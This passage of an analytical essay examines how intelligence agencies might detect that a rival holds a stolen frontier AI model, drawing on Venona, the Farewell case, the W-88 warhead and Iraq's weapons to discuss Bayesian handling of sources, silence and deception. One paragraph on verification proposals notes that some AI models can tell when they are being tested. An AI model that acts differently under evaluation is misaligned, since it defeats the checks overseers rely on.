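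A fairer test is whether a rule written beforehand would have picked out DeepSeek without also picking out fifty others. The rule "owns more than 10,000 advanced chips and publishes new training methods" would have picked out at most five companies, including DeepSeek, and most of them were large companies that everyone was already watching. So the objection applies to the evidence from the office and the city subsidies, but not to the evidence from the chips and the papers. By mid-2024 an analyst could reasonably have concluded that DeepSeek was a serious laboratory, but nobody could have predicted Nvidia's $593 billion loss in market value from the same documents.

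An agency that has been surprised once may overreact the next time. Recorded Future compares the mood after R1 to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American leaders had inaccurate data on Soviet missiles and feared the worst. Reliable satellite pictures corrected that view in 1961. If analysts now treat every strong Chinese model as a sign of something hidden, they will often conclude that a stolen model exists when none does.

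DeepSeek was also an easy case, because it published its weights and much of its method. A security specialist quoted in a later Cipher Brief article points out that China also operates models that aren't publicly available, so the real gap with American models may be smaller or larger than it appears. Outsiders can't see the output side of the test for those models either.

### When the papers stop

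A laboratory may reveal secret work by ceasing to publish. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to read foreign journals. Two years earlier, he and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and he saw that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject, which had been one of the busiest in physics in 1939. Flyorov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and he told Stalin so in a letter that April.

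He was right, because American physicists had begun holding back such papers in 1940. The letter's influence is less certain, because Soviet agents had been sending reports about the British bomb project since the previous autumn.

Flyorov's inference was strong because little else could explain what he saw. Physicists normally published quickly and had no commercial reason to withhold results. Many had left for war work such as radar, but that would have reduced publication across all of physics, and the journals were still printing papers on other subjects.

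AI companies often publish less for reasons unrelated to theft. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. Suppose that 60 per cent of laboratories with a stolen model would publish less over the following year, but so would 40 per cent of those without one. A drop in publishing would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so an analyst who had put the chance of theft at 2 per cent should raise it to about 3 per cent.

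A lack of publications might be slightly more informative in China, where, as Chan notes, many companies publish their weights along with detailed reports. A company that stopped doing so would attract attention, but it might only want to start charging for its models. The House committees say that "the monetization phase has begun" for China's free models, and Alibaba had already kept the weights of its largest Qwen model private in 2025.

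A narrower gap in publication would be more interesting, such as several researchers at one laboratory no longer publishing on a single subject or attending conferences while their colleagues carry on as before. That pattern is closer to what Flyorov saw, but it points to secret work rather than a stolen model. A laboratory that steals a model may have no research on it to stop publishing, and a clever thief would keep publishing ordinary papers.

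### Losing sources, and a proposal to watch research

Foreign analysts can read fewer Chinese documents than they could a few years ago. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations and conference papers, and commercial databases of company records also restricted access from abroad. Other researchers can't easily check the largest study of its kind, by Probasco and colleagues, because the requests it examined are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues also left out references to individual documents, partly because the material is sensitive, but they invite readers with questions to contact them.

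This also makes trends harder to interpret. If fewer tenders named DeepSeek next year, the PLA might have lost interest, moved its purchases to a closed site, or learned from the published studies what to leave out.

Scher's paper asks how countries could check that nobody was continuing banned AI research, in a future where governments had broader rights to inspect. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. He lists 28 possible methods, from code reviews to sting operations, and open sources play a modest part. He thinks they could catch people who break the rules openly, for instance by publishing results on principle, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature to help verify nuclear commitments. To find secret projects, he relies mainly on whistleblowers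 and intelligence services.

One of the 28 is a version of the input-output test, in which inspectors would test AI models for "unexplained capability gains". The test would work better under a halt than it does now, because training and research would be restricted and any clear improvement would need explaining. Today every laboratory is improving, and the analyst has to judge whether one is improving too fast. Scher cautions that inspectors would need access to the model, that nobody can reliably predict how inputs turn into abilities, and that some models can tell when they are being tested. He concludes that a surprising score could justify an investigation but would not be enough to settle it.

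He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for a government to track many of them through hiring and travel. But he also expects AI systems to take over a growing share of the research, and hiring and travel records wouldn't show that work. Anyone who stole a model good enough to do research, and had the chips to run it, would need fewer of the researchers analysts can track.

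## Human sources and intercepted communications

A laboratory can stop publishing and leave a stolen model out of its tenders, but the people who work with the model still know about it, and most of them have to talk to someone. An intelligence service that reaches the right person can learn where the model came from, who may use it and what its holders want it for, none of which it can learn from satellite images or power readings.

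### Who knows what

Knowledge about a stolen model is usually divided among several people. The officer who received the files knows where they came from. The administrator who approves accounts knows which units use the model. The leaders who fund the project know what they intend to do with it, if they have decided. An engineer who keeps the servers running may know none of this. A manager may have told the engineer that another department built the model, so an honest source could still be wrong about the theft.

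Intercepted messages have similar gaps. A naval bureau's request for more accounts would show who wants the model but not who made it. Even when an intelligence service can't read the messages, it can sometimes see which offices exchange them. Sudden contact between an AI laboratory and a hacking unit would be worth investigating.

Intentions are more likely to come up in conversation. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Nobody has proved the charge or publicly tied it to a state. But an intelligence service that suspected a foreign laboratory of holding a stolen model would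 want to listen to similar meetings there.

### Why a small team is hard to reach

If each member of a project independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of talking to a foreign intelligence service in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people talked would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is 99 per cent for a project of 1,000 people, 39 per cent for 100 people and 5 per cent for ten. The 0.5 per cent is invented, but any small figure produces the same pattern. A real team of ten would probably be even less likely to have someone talk, since its managers can pick people they trust and would notice if one began to behave oddly.

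Ten people may be enough to run a stolen model, since one copy needs only about sixteen chips under the earlier assumptions. If they all work in one building on a network with no outside connections, an eavesdropper would have very little to intercept. Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that leave much of a physical trace.

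The team running a stolen model becomes easier to reach when it starts to serve other people. Users in another city need a connection to the model, or a courier to carry their questions and answers. They also need training, and they will complain when the model is slow. A state that wants wide use of a stolen model therefore has to accept more risk of discovery than one that keeps the model for a single laboratory.

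An intelligence service can also try to encourage insiders to talk. Scher proposes secure, anonymous channels for people who want to report a secret project, asylum that extends to their families, and large payments. He models the payments on an American programme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from companies that break securities law, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He wrote these proposals for an international treaty, but none of them requires the other government's consent. However, an engineer inside a closed military facility might never hear of the offer, and would take a far greater risk than informants in the American programme do.

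### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) counts at least four people at the Los Alamos laboratory who reported to Soviet intelligence through couriers. The American government learned of the spying early. In autumn 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and revealed that Soviet agents had penetrated the project.

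It was much harder to find out how far the Soviets had got. In October 1946 American analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. A memorandum of July 1948, excerpted in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. CIA analysts repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. According to Burr (2009), they did so again on 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

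The test came almost a year before the earliest date that the analysts thought even remotely possible. Fay (2014) objects to historians who treat these papers as failed predictions, because intelligence estimates aren't meant to predict. That is a reasonable defence of an estimate when the event falls near one end of its range, but it doesn't help much when the event falls outside the range, as it did here.

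In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) blames the analysts' handling of the evidence. They assumed that the Soviets would progress at roughly the American pace and that a shortage of uranium would slow them down. Their figures for Soviet uranium came from prewar geological surveys, which missed deposits the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

A human source had given them reason to doubt those figures. From December 1946, a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was producing very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. The amount soon reached 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for a Soviet uranium plant. The analysts calculated that 30 tons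 of calcium a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They believed Soviet mines could not support that much, so they kept the mining figures and discounted the calcium evidence.

Many of them were physicists and engineers, and Steury suggests they may not have been used to information from secret sources. An AI analyst could easily make the same mistake. If a source reported that a laboratory was running a model far better than its known chips could have trained, the analyst might reject the report because of the chip count, even though the chip count was the weaker evidence.

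The analysts also ignored what the theft had done for the Soviets. According to Steury, the CIA's estimators still thought in July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project, even though British police had arrested Klaus Fuchs, the most important spy at Los Alamos, five months earlier. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

### What Venona revealed, and when

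American codebreakers had meanwhile begun to read messages about the spying. Soviet code clerks turned words into numbers and then added random numbers from a printed pad, each page of which they were supposed to use only once. Used properly, this system can't be broken. But in early 1942, under the strain of the war, the KGB's printing centre made duplicates of more than 35,000 pages. If two coded messages *a* and *b* have the same random numbers *k* added to them, an eavesdropper can subtract one from the other:

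(*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*.

The random numbers cancel out, leaving two ordinary coded messages mixed together, which skilled people can slowly separate. The US Army's codebreakers, whose organisation later became part of the NSA, did this in the Venona programme.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1943 | The Army begins to study stored Soviet messages |
| November 1944 | Codebreakers find a way into the KGB's cipher |
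| December 1946 | Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reads a two-year-old message that lists leading Manhattan Project scientists |
| Autumn 1947 | The Army tells the FBI about the programme |
| Summer 1949 | Investigators identify the agent code-named CHARLES and REST as Fuchs |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its bomb |
| 1950 | The FBI identifies the agent code-named LIBERAL as Julius Rosenberg |
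| 1953 | The Army's successors officially brief the CIA |

NSA's own history, *The Venona Story*, says that nobody ever read these messages in real time. The codebreakers could read 49 per cent of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 1.8 per cent of those from 1942.

The messages the Americans read dealt more with the theft than with how the stolen information was used. In an April 1945 message, Moscow told New York that Fuchs's information on the bomb was "of great value". That is direct evidence that somebody in Moscow had looked at the material and wanted more. But the messages were between spies and their headquarters, so they couldn't show how the Soviet scientists were progressing. To learn that, the Americans would have needed the scientists' own messages or a source among the scientists.

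Code names caused further delay. Codebreakers first read about LIBERAL in 1947, but the FBI took three more years to identify him. A laboratory with a stolen model would presumably give it a code name too, and an analyst reading an intercepted message that praised the results of "Project Lantern" couldn't tell from it that Lantern was an American model.

The people with the best evidence of Soviet spying also didn't share it with those who were estimating its results. The CIA had no official briefing on Venona until four years after the test. Soviet intelligence learned of the programme sooner, through two KGB agents. William Weisband worked in the codebreakers' Russian section, and Kim Philby received summaries of the translations as Britain's representative in Washington. If an AI model were stolen, the victim's security staff or the FBI would probably have the first evidence, while other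 analysts judged the progress of foreign laboratories. If the two groups didn't talk, those analysts might credit a rival's engineers with abilities that came from the stolen model.

A stolen AI model can be put to use much faster than a stolen bomb design. Even with Fuchs's description of the American bomb, the Soviets had to mine uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, and their first production reactor didn't start until June 1948. That gave Western intelligence about four years between the theft and the test to find evidence. A thief with a complete AI model, chips and competent engineers could be using the model within days. Messages that took two years to read would be nearly useless for limiting the damage, though they might still identify the spy.

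Running a model also produces nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet test. An American weather plane collected some of that dust over the Pacific on 3 September 1949, and analysts learned that they had been wrong. Analysts who underestimated a rival's use of a stolen model might never learn of their mistake.

### The Farewell documents

French intelligence had better luck in 1981, when a KGB officer named Vladimir Vetrov volunteered an account of how Soviet industry used what the KGB stole. Vetrov worked in Directorate T, which collected foreign science and technology, and over about a year he gave the French some 4,000 documents. They code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981, and the CIA then received the material too.

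The documents were so revealing because Soviet officials had kept careful records. The Military-Industrial Commission gathered requests from the ministries that built weapons and passed them to the intelligence services as tasks. The ministries then reported what they had received and what it had been worth to them. In 1980 the commission set about 3,600 tasks, and the services completed roughly 1,100 of them within the year, which benefited about 3,400 research projects. Vetrov's office helped run this system, so he could see both the theft and its results. He also identified more than 200 KGB officers who were collecting technology in the West.

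Some of what Western governments did next is well documented. In April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials, and other countries also expelled Soviet officials. In 1985 the United States published a long report on how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology.

There is much less evidence for the claims of sabotage. Gus Weiss, who had worked on the case at the White House, wrote in a CIA journal in 1996 that the Americans had fed the KGB doctored computer chips, flawed turbines for a gas pipeline and misleading plans. He was in a position to know, but he was also a participant who was proud of the operation, and the records that could confirm his account are not public. In 2004 Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, wrote in his memoir that sabotaged software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Weiss's article doesn't mention an explosion. A retired KGB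 officer from the region remembered an explosion that year but blamed poor construction and said it did little damage. No known record from the time supports Reed's account, so the explosion is not an established result of the Farewell case.

The most useful lesson for AI is that administrators can be good sources, because any large organisation that shares out a scarce resource keeps records of who gets it. If a government lent a stolen model to several ministries, an office would have to allot computing time, approve users and report on whether the model was helping. A clerk there could reveal more about how the model was used than the engineer who ran it. But the ten-person team described above wouldn't need such an office, so it might not keep these records.

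Nobody can plan on finding a source like Vetrov, either. He approached the French himself. The supply of documents ended in February 1982, when Soviet police arrested him for stabbing his mistress and killing a man who came to help her. The Soviet authorities later discovered his espionage and executed him.

Soviet industry also depended on a constant supply of new parts, samples and drawings, which gave the West time to study the supply system and perhaps to tamper with it. Someone who steals a complete set of weights needs nothing more from the developer, so there might be no supply left to interrupt by the time a source describes the operation.

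### The W-88 warhead

In 1995 a man approached the CIA outside China with a Chinese document, marked secret, that contained design information on several American nuclear warheads. One was the W-88, which arms submarine missiles and was then the most modern warhead in the arsenal. Intelligence services call a person who turns up uninvited a *walk-in*. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent him, according to the 1999 report of a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox.

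Analysts nevertheless accepted that the document contained genuine American secrets, because they could check its details against the real designs without having to trust the man. But they couldn't learn from the comparison why China would reveal its own spying, or how it had obtained the information.

Investigators got the second question badly wrong. They concentrated on Los Alamos, which had designed the W-88, and on one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, although people at many other places had access to similar information. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling files but never with passing secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. In October 2000 the Washington Post reported that a fuller translation of the walk-in's papers had shifted suspicion towards the Defense Department and its contractors. The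 walk-in had delivered thousands of pages, much of which had waited years for a translator.

American intelligence agencies were more careful in assessing what China had gained. In a public summary in April 1999, they said that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons. They didn't know whether China had any blueprints. They thought it more likely that Chinese designers had used the information to guide their own work than to copy American warheads. China's progress had also drawn on other sources, they said, such as published papers, contacts with foreign scientists and its own research, and they couldn't determine how much each had contributed. So far, the spying had not led to any apparent modernisation of China's deployed nuclear forces, according to the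 summary.

This is a good template for a report on a stolen AI model, because it assesses theft, benefit and deployment separately and acknowledges what the agencies didn't know. A modern version might conclude that a laboratory held some American model weights, that the weights had probably helped its research, and that nobody could tell how much they had contributed to its latest model.

The finding on deployment would be far harder to reproduce for a stolen AI model. Satellites can count the missiles that carry warheads, and countries usually test new designs, as China did until 1996. The agencies therefore had some grounds for confidence when they reported seeing no new weapons in service. People using an AI model at their desks leave nothing similar to count, so not seeing such use would be much weaker evidence that it wasn't happening.

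The difference between guiding and copying also matters less for AI, because a full set of weights is the finished product. But if the thief took only training methods or the model's architecture, the 1999 wording would apply almost exactly.

A walk-in who brought an AI model's weights could at least offer better proof, because the model's developer could check the weights regardless of who had sent him. His account of who was using them would still depend on his word.

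### Whether agencies are told to look

Intelligence services never have enough recruiters, linguists or analysts, so what they learn depends heavily on what they have been told to look for. The American office that misjudged the Soviet bomb wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and Steury notes that none focused on atomic energy. The Air Force did better because Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, had ordered it in September 1947 to detect foreign atomic tests. Even so, its patrols became routine only in the spring of 1949, a few months before the first Soviet test.

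American intelligence agencies rank their subjects in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which is secret. Outsiders can only look for hints of the rankings in public documents, most of which are about protecting American companies.

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI gave officials 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities, in order to better identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI developers and their suppliers. An agency following that instruction would try to learn who was planning to steal a model, but would not necessarily track the model after it was stolen.

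The clearest public call for collection is in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommends that agencies prioritise, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. A foreign laboratory running a stolen frontier model would surely qualify. But the recommendation doesn't mention theft, and such a plan carries less weight than an order with a deadline and a budget.

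Congress has been more concerned with defence. The intelligence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, requires the NSA to produce guidance on the security weaknesses of advanced AI and its supply chain. The defence bill also sets up a Pentagon committee on future AI, whose work includes assessing rivals' progress. That is closer to the subject, but the committee still needs somebody to collect the facts. Intelligence authorisation acts also come with classified annexes, where Congress can be more specific.

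*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) covers a House Intelligence Committee hearing held on 21 July 2026 on threats to the United States 25 years after the 11 September attacks. Former officials asked for more resources to protect AI companies from foreign spies. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said that Chinese intelligence would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, complained that the long counterterrorism campaign had drawn people away from tracking Chinese espionage. The article adds that the White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI but hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one for quantum technology. It mentions no call at the hearing to find out what foreign laboratories do with what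 they steal.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn China expanding espionage, cyber operations targeting American states* describes a separate hearing days earlier, where members had heard similar warnings about espionage in the American states. One witness said that state and local officials are often the first to notice signs of spying, but that secrecy rules and disconnected databases make those signs hard to share. Secrecy also limited the sharing of Venona intelligence, though far fewer offices were involved.

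Feith came closest to describing the danger in his testimony to the same committee, when he asked members to imagine the Chinese army using a stolen frontier model to find weak points in American military networks during a war over Taiwan. Yet none of his five recommendations is about finding out whether China has such a model or is preparing to use it this way. For AI laboratories, he wants threat warnings, better vetting of staff and quicker responses to break-ins, which would all help prevent a theft but do little about one that had already succeeded.

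A few people have called for more collection abroad. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece on the DeepSeek surprise recommends that the President direct the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to focus more on foreign technology, especially China's. It also proposes a new centre to plan this collection and work with American industry. That would help with the expertise required, since recruiters need to know which engineers to approach and analysts need to recognise a model's architecture in a stolen file. But the piece is about economic competition, and it treats technology theft mainly as something to prevent.

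The public record may make American collection look weaker than it is. Protecting models overlaps with tracking stolen ones, because the best way to learn what Chinese intelligence wants to steal is to have a source inside it, and that source might also hear where the stolen files went. The September advisory on distillation contained details that seem to have come from inside Chinese companies, and the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China has a classified annex. American agencies are evidently watching Chinese AI companies, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone has been told to find out who is using a stolen American model, and for what.

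## Combining the evidence: false alarms, silence and deception

An agency that looked for a stolen model would probably collect several pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. Zlotnick wrote in *A Theorem for Prediction*, a declassified CIA article, that evidence seldom proves an explanation. It usually makes one somewhat more probable and another somewhat less. Analysts often combine these changes in probability in their heads, where they can easily make mistakes, especially when one piece of evidence depends on another.

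### One strong model, three explanations

Suppose a foreign laboratory releases a surprisingly strong model. An analyst starts with a 60 per cent probability that the laboratory developed it independently, 35 per cent that it distilled an American model through its interface, and 5 per cent that it built its own model from stolen weights. The figures in this example are invented, and the example assumes that exactly one explanation is true.

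A comparison of outputs then shows that the new model closely matches the American one. The analyst thinks such a match would turn up 5 per cent of the time after independent development, 60 per cent after distillation and 90 per cent after theft. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the starting ones. If *P*(*H*) is the probability of an explanation before the evidence *E*, and *P*(*E* given *H*) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true, the new probability is

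*P*(*H* given *E*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* given *H*) ÷ *P*(*E*).

*P*(*E*) is the sum of the products *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* given *H*) for the three explanations. The products are 0.045 for theft, 0.21 for distillation and 0.03 for independent development, which add up to 0.285. The probability of theft given *E* is therefore 0.045 ÷ 0.285, or about 16 per cent.

Next, a human source reports that the laboratory has the American weights. The analyst estimates a 30 per cent chance of receiving such a report if the theft happened, since most thefts would have no source close enough to know, and a 2 per cent chance if it didn't.

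| Explanation | At the start | Chance of a match | After the match | Chance of the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | 60% | 0.05 | 11% | 0.02 | 3% |
| Distillation | 35% | 0.6 | 74% | 0.02 | 23% |
| Theft | 5% | 0.9 | 16% | 0.3 | 74% |

The match triples the probability of theft, but distillation is still almost five times as probable. Anyone who announced a theft at that point would be wrong about five times in six. The human source's report makes theft the most probable explanation, because the report is fifteen times as probable under theft as under either of the other explanations.

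The final 74 per cent depends heavily on guesses that sensible people could dispute. If the analyst had started with a 1 per cent probability of theft and shared the rest between the other explanations in much the same proportions, the answer would be about 35 per cent. With the original starting probabilities, but false reports arriving 5 per cent of the time instead of 2, it would be 53 per cent. The arithmetic is still useful because the analyst has to estimate how often the evidence would appear if the suspicion were wrong, rather than checking only whether a report fits the theory of theft, which nearly every report will seem to do.

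False alarms also become more common as an agency asks more people. If twenty sources each have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a theft, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them will. A minister who hears only that "a source" has reported the theft should then put its probability at about 36 per cent, not 74. The minister should also ask about the other nineteen, because their silence would be strong evidence against the theft if they were as well placed as the first source, but would mean very little if they were unlikely to hear of it.

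### Counting the same evidence twice

The second step of the calculation fails if the source was repeating the first piece of evidence. Suppose a newspaper has reported the match, and the source, who works in the laboratory's marketing department, reads the article and tells his handler that the laboratory has the American model. He would have said so whether or not anyone had stolen it, so his report is equally probable under all three explanations and the probability of theft stays at 16 per cent.

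Usually the agency won't know which kind of source it has. Suppose that, before the source reported, his handler thought he was equally likely to have real access or to be merely passing on talk. Suppose also that a source who merely passes on talk would report a theft 30 per cent of the time, whether or not one had happened. The probability of the report is then 0.3 if there was a theft and 0.16 if there wasn't, and the probability of theft given the report is 26 per cent.

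That is well below 45 per cent, the midpoint between 16 and 74, because sources who pass on hearsay produce far more false reports than sources with access do. If no theft had happened, about 94 per cent of the reports of one would be hearsay. Even moderate doubt about where a source got his information should therefore take away most of his report's weight.

Technical evidence can have the same fault. An analyst might run three similar tests on the model's outputs, get three matches and multiply them as if each were new evidence. The estimated probability of theft would rise from 16 per cent to about a third, although the tests had measured the same resemblance three times. The September advisory on distillation and Anthropic's report may overlap in the same way.

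The best remedy is a checkable detail that the source couldn't have found in public, such as the developer's internal name for a checkpoint. A good handler will first ask the source how he knows, because that is easier.

### What it means to find nothing

If a search had any chance of finding something, then finding nothing makes it at least slightly less probable that the thing is there. How much less depends on how good the search was. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong as a rule of probability. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, used it when United Nations inspectors failed to find banned weapons in Iraq.

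Let *p* be the probability that a rival holds a stolen model and *d* the chance that the agency would have found it. If there are no false alarms, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

With *p* at 30 per cent and *d* at 40 per cent, this is 0.18 ÷ 0.88, so an agency that has looked and found nothing should still put the chance that the rival has the model at about 20 per cent.

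| Chance that the search would find a held model | Probability of possession after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

Estimating *d* is difficult. An agency that hunts for missile sites can check how many known sites its methods would have found. There is no public list of stolen frontier models to test methods against, so the 40 per cent is a guess, and it is probably too high for a model on a closed network.

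Repeated searches tend to fail for the same reason as the first, because a room that satellites couldn't see into in March will still be closed to them in June. Three searches of this quality would bring the probability down to 8 per cent if they were independent, but shared blind spots make the reduction smaller.

Silence also counts more heavily against some kinds of possession than others. Suppose the 30 per cent consists of a 15 per cent chance that many ministries are using the model and a 15 per cent chance that one small team has it. If collection would detect wide use 80 per cent of the time and the small team only 5 per cent, finding nothing cuts the first possibility to about 3 per cent and leaves the second at about 16 per cent. The agency could then fairly tell a minister that wide use is very improbable, but not that possession is.

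### Hiding, boasting and planting

The example so far does not account for deception. A holder of stolen weights has good reason to hide them, which makes any search less likely to succeed. It also has good reason to credit its results to its own researchers, so a technical paper that explains a strong model is weaker evidence of independent development than it looks, unless outsiders can repeat the work.

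Others may pretend to have a model they don't have. An extortionist would do this to get paid, and a government might do it to frighten a neighbour. A third party could also plant evidence against a laboratory, perhaps to bring sanctions on a competitor or to start a quarrel between two states.

In each case the analyst needs to ask who could have produced the evidence, how much effort it would have taken, and who would gain. An anonymous message takes almost no effort to write, so one is nearly as likely to appear if there was no theft as if there was. Matching weights are much harder to fake, but they prove only that whoever delivered the files had them, not that the accused laboratory did.

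Planted evidence can mislead analysts a second time if, once they discover the deception, they reject genuine evidence for the same conclusion. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, forged documents circulated about an Iraqi purchase of uranium in Africa. *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (The Independent, 2004), an edited text of Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons, reports that the British government didn't have the forgeries when it made its assessment. The government had relied on several other sources, who said that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to seek uranium. Butler considered that intelligence credible, though it didn't establish that Iraq had bought any. The forgeries therefore don't weaken the British assessment, which should be judged on its other sources.

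Suspecting deception is risky, because an analyst can explain away any evidence by supposing a clever enough deceiver. But if a search never produces false alarms, Bayes' rule implies that finding nothing can't raise the probability that an adversary has a stolen model. It can only lower that probability or leave it unchanged. Such a search is certain to find nothing when there is no model, and finding nothing can't be more likely than that when there is one, however well it is hidden.

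### Iraq's weapons

American and British assessments of Iraq in 2002 broke that rule and several others. That October, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of either type of weapon. The Butler review concluded that before the war Iraq had intended to resume its banned programmes when it could, but had no significant stocks of usable chemical or biological weapons, and possibly none at all.

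The claim that Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories rested mainly on one defector, code-named Curveball, whom a foreign intelligence service was questioning. The American estimate attributed the claim to several sources, but Curveball had supplied about a hundred reports and two other people had supplied one each. The agencies had already judged a fourth source to be a fabricator. The Pentagon service that distributed Curveball's reports didn't vet him because it thought this was the analysts' job. The analysts checked whether his story was technically plausible.

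They also took other intelligence as confirmation because it suggested that some things were where Curveball said they were. A CIA officer objected that this showed only that Curveball had been to the place, not that he knew of any weapons work there, and that he might have learned some of what he knew from public material. Curveball may have been in much the same position as the marketing employee with his newspaper.

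One bad source can also distort assessments beyond his own subject. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, an account of the American commission that investigated the failure, reports that Curveball influenced assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. Some chemical weapons analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a programme, but Curveball's reports led them to reason that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The commission concluded that being "seduced by a human source who is telling lies" is worse than having no human source.

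Analysts had sound reasons to start with a high prior. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had concealed a nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and American agencies had been embarrassed by how much they had missed. But nothing the analysts were likely to see could then lower that prior. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories took, some analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellite surveillance. A CIA memorandum treated years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. That was a reasonable inference if the laboratories existed, but the same searches should have made the agency less sure that they did.

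The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts weren't told how much it had increased. They saw more activity at ammunition depots and mistakenly concluded that Iraq was doing more there, when much of the apparent increase may have come from the additional photographs. An agency that assigns more people to one AI laboratory will likewise hear of more odd deliveries and closed meetings there, even if the laboratory has changed nothing.

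Butler reviewed five main human sources of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, and found problems with the reporting from three. One had reported with authority on some subjects, but on others was "passing on what he had heard within his circle". A second had relied on a sub-source whose reports were open to doubt, and SIS withdrew the reports of a third. The other two sources still seemed reliable after the war, and their reports had been less worrying than those from the first three.

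Errors could also arise in how officials reported what a source had said. According to a passage of Butler's report quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the source on mobile laboratories would not have supported a claim of recently produced stocks if officials had reported him correctly. The best-known British claim was that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In a statement to Parliament, the Foreign Office minister Symons (2004) noted Butler's finding that the validity of that line of reporting had come into question.

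Butler offered several reasons for the bad reporting, and each could recur in reporting on a stolen model. Reports had passed through long chains of people. SIS had asked agents with good records about matters well outside their usual subjects, as it might now ask a dependable source on missile parts about neural networks. It had also believed untried agents more readily than usual because sources were scarce and the need was urgent. Officials had kept an important report from the technical experts who could have judged it, in order to protect one source. With a stolen model, the relevant experts might work for the developer, outside government, which would make sharing the report even harder.

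### The opposite mistake

If an agency waited for proof before reporting a stolen model, to avoid another false alarm like the one over Iraq's weapons, it would miss most thefts, because proof would usually require obtaining the rival's files. A missed theft can also do serious harm, because the developer may leave open the route the thief used and the government may plan around a lead that no longer exists. American analysts erred in this direction when they underestimated Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb.

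Butler found that British assessments tended to over-react to earlier mistakes, so that one kind of error led to the other. He remarked that people remember under-estimates but forget over-estimates because over-estimates seem less damaging, and he asked for attention to both.

In 1990 and 1991, a few doubtful reports suggested that Iraq might have plague as a weapon. Butler thought the government was right to take precautions, since its troops were about to fight there. But British assessments continued to mention plague until March 2003, with little new evidence, and moved between "possibly" and "probably". Officials had gradually come to believe in a threat that they had at first only taken reasonable precautions against.

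American analysts in 2002 also leaned towards the worst case because soldiers would soon face whatever Iraq had, and they didn't tell their readers that they were doing so. This is another form of double counting, because the possible damage can influence both the estimate and the decision. If the probability of theft is 16 per cent, a minister may decide that the possible damage justifies acting. If the analyst has already raised the figure to 50 per cent because a theft would be so damaging, and the minister then allows for the damage again, the government will act on an exaggerated risk.

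### Putting the judgement into words

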